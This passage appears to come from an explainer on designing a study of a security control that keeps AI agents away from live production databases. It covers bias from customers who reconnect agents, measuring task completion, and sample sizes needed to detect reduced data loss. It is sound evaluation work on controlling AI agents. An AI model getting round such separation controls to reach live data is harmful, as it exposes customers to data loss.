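- **Main source of bias:** customers who reconnect the agent to the live database. They probably have the riskiest jobs, so removing them from the results would make the protected group look safer than it is. The company should keep every project in its original group, even if this makes the control look weaker.

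The study would also have to record how many tasks the agents finish, since a control that prevents all damage by stopping the agents from doing any work isn't much use.

The size of the study depends on how common the harm is. If 1% of unprotected projects lose data in six months and the security control halves that, the company needs about 4,700 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 0.1% lose data, it needs about 47,000 in each. A small company could not run the larger study alone, but several hosts could agree to measure the same outcome and combine their results.

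A result of no difference would also be informative if the company had stated beforehand what effect it expected. With 5,000 projects in each group and the same 1% loss rate in both, the company could reasonably reject the claim that separation halves data loss for these customers. It could not rule out a 10% reduction, which would take a much larger study to detect.
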